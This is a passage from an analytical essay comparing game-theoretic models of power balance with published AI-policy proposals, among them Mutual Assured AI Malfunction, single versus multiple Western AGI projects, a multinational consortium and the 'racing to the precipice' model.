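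These examples simplify by assuming that strength keeps doubling. METR measured progress on a scale of test scores, and nobody knows how many points on that scale correspond to a doubling of power. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Writers on AI policy have drawn opposite conclusions from the possibility that one side pulls ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treated states as the players. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project that came close to producing AI far beyond human ability, because the rival might then be able to dominate everyone else. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and end with physical attacks on data centres. Since every state can expect this, they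 argued, none can safely bid for dominance. They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The threat of sabotage is much closer to Burns's deterrence than to a balance of allocations, because a state doesn't have to match its rival unit for unit. Wrecking a data centre takes far fewer resources than building one. If sabotage works, China could deter the United States with a tenth of the world's compute, even though no balanced allocation would exist.

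The proposal also relies on the motive for preventive war that Ordeshook, Niou and Rose found under unequal growth, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat alone would be enough. To make the arrangement more stable, they suggested that states build data centres away from cities and tell each other clearly how they would escalate. They argued by analogy with nuclear strategy and did not formally model what each side would gain or lose.

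Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the analogy with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), as did Peter Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack everyone can see, whereas a state sabotaging a rival's AI research has to strike first, at a point nobody has defined, against work it may not be able to observe. The sabotage may also only delay the developer, particularly if it has spread its work over many sites.

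The evidence from 2026 supports the worry that AI progress is hard for outsiders to observe. Epoch AI, which specializes in estimating computing power, could narrow Google DeepMind's total at the end of 2025 only to between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The commentator thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its progress had not generally sped up. METR could see the acceleration clearly because it had scores for unreleased models. Intelligence agencies may know more than Epoch AI does, but a state that has to guess could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

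### Several developers, one leader or a joint project

Some writers want several developers of comparable strength because they fear what a single one could do. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), mainly because they thought it would concentrate too much power. They found the overall effect on racing unclear, because merging would remove some competition but could also provoke a more intense race with China.

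Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discussed a similar hope in *My techno-optimism* (2023), that if many groups build many AIs, none will become much more powerful than the rest. He found the idea interesting but worried that the balance would be unstable. Neither work uses a formal model.

The allocation theorem gives this position less support than it might seem to. It permits a balance even when one player holds 49 per cent of the resources, which is far more inequality than supporters of the position would accept. The coalition models support it even less. In Polborn and Polborn's model, for example, near-equality tempts two players to attack the third. Two companies cannot conquer a third, but they could combine against it by merging or by sharing chips and research that they withhold from it.

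Others think a clear lead is safer. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States needs a healthy lead over China to have time to make its most powerful systems safe. He expected the government to take charge of the effort. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), favoured a coalition of democracies that would gain an advantage in AI, limit its adversaries' access to chips and offer to share the benefits with countries that joined.

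In the models' terms, Amodei's coalition would be a hegemonic alliance, and most of the world's AI compute is already on the territory of its most important member. Two blocs can balance only if they are exactly equal, so this strategy is meant to create imbalance. Its success would depend on what the stronger side did with its lead, which none of the models can predict. Both essays argue from strategy and history.

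A joint international project would replace the rivals with a single institution. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), along with a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. There would be no rival developer to balance against, and the danger would instead depend on which governments controlled the institution and whether they could stop one another from taking it over. That resembles the junta modeled by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin more than a system of states, although the proposal models neither.

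One well-known argument for having fewer competitors does rest on mathematics. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given skill level and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and the less careful it was, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. In equilibrium, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more for winning than skill does.

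In the race model, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. In the allocation models, information about rivals instead helps cautious states reach a balance. The results differ because the race has a single prize and ends when somebody wins it, while Özgüler's states only have to hold their fronts.
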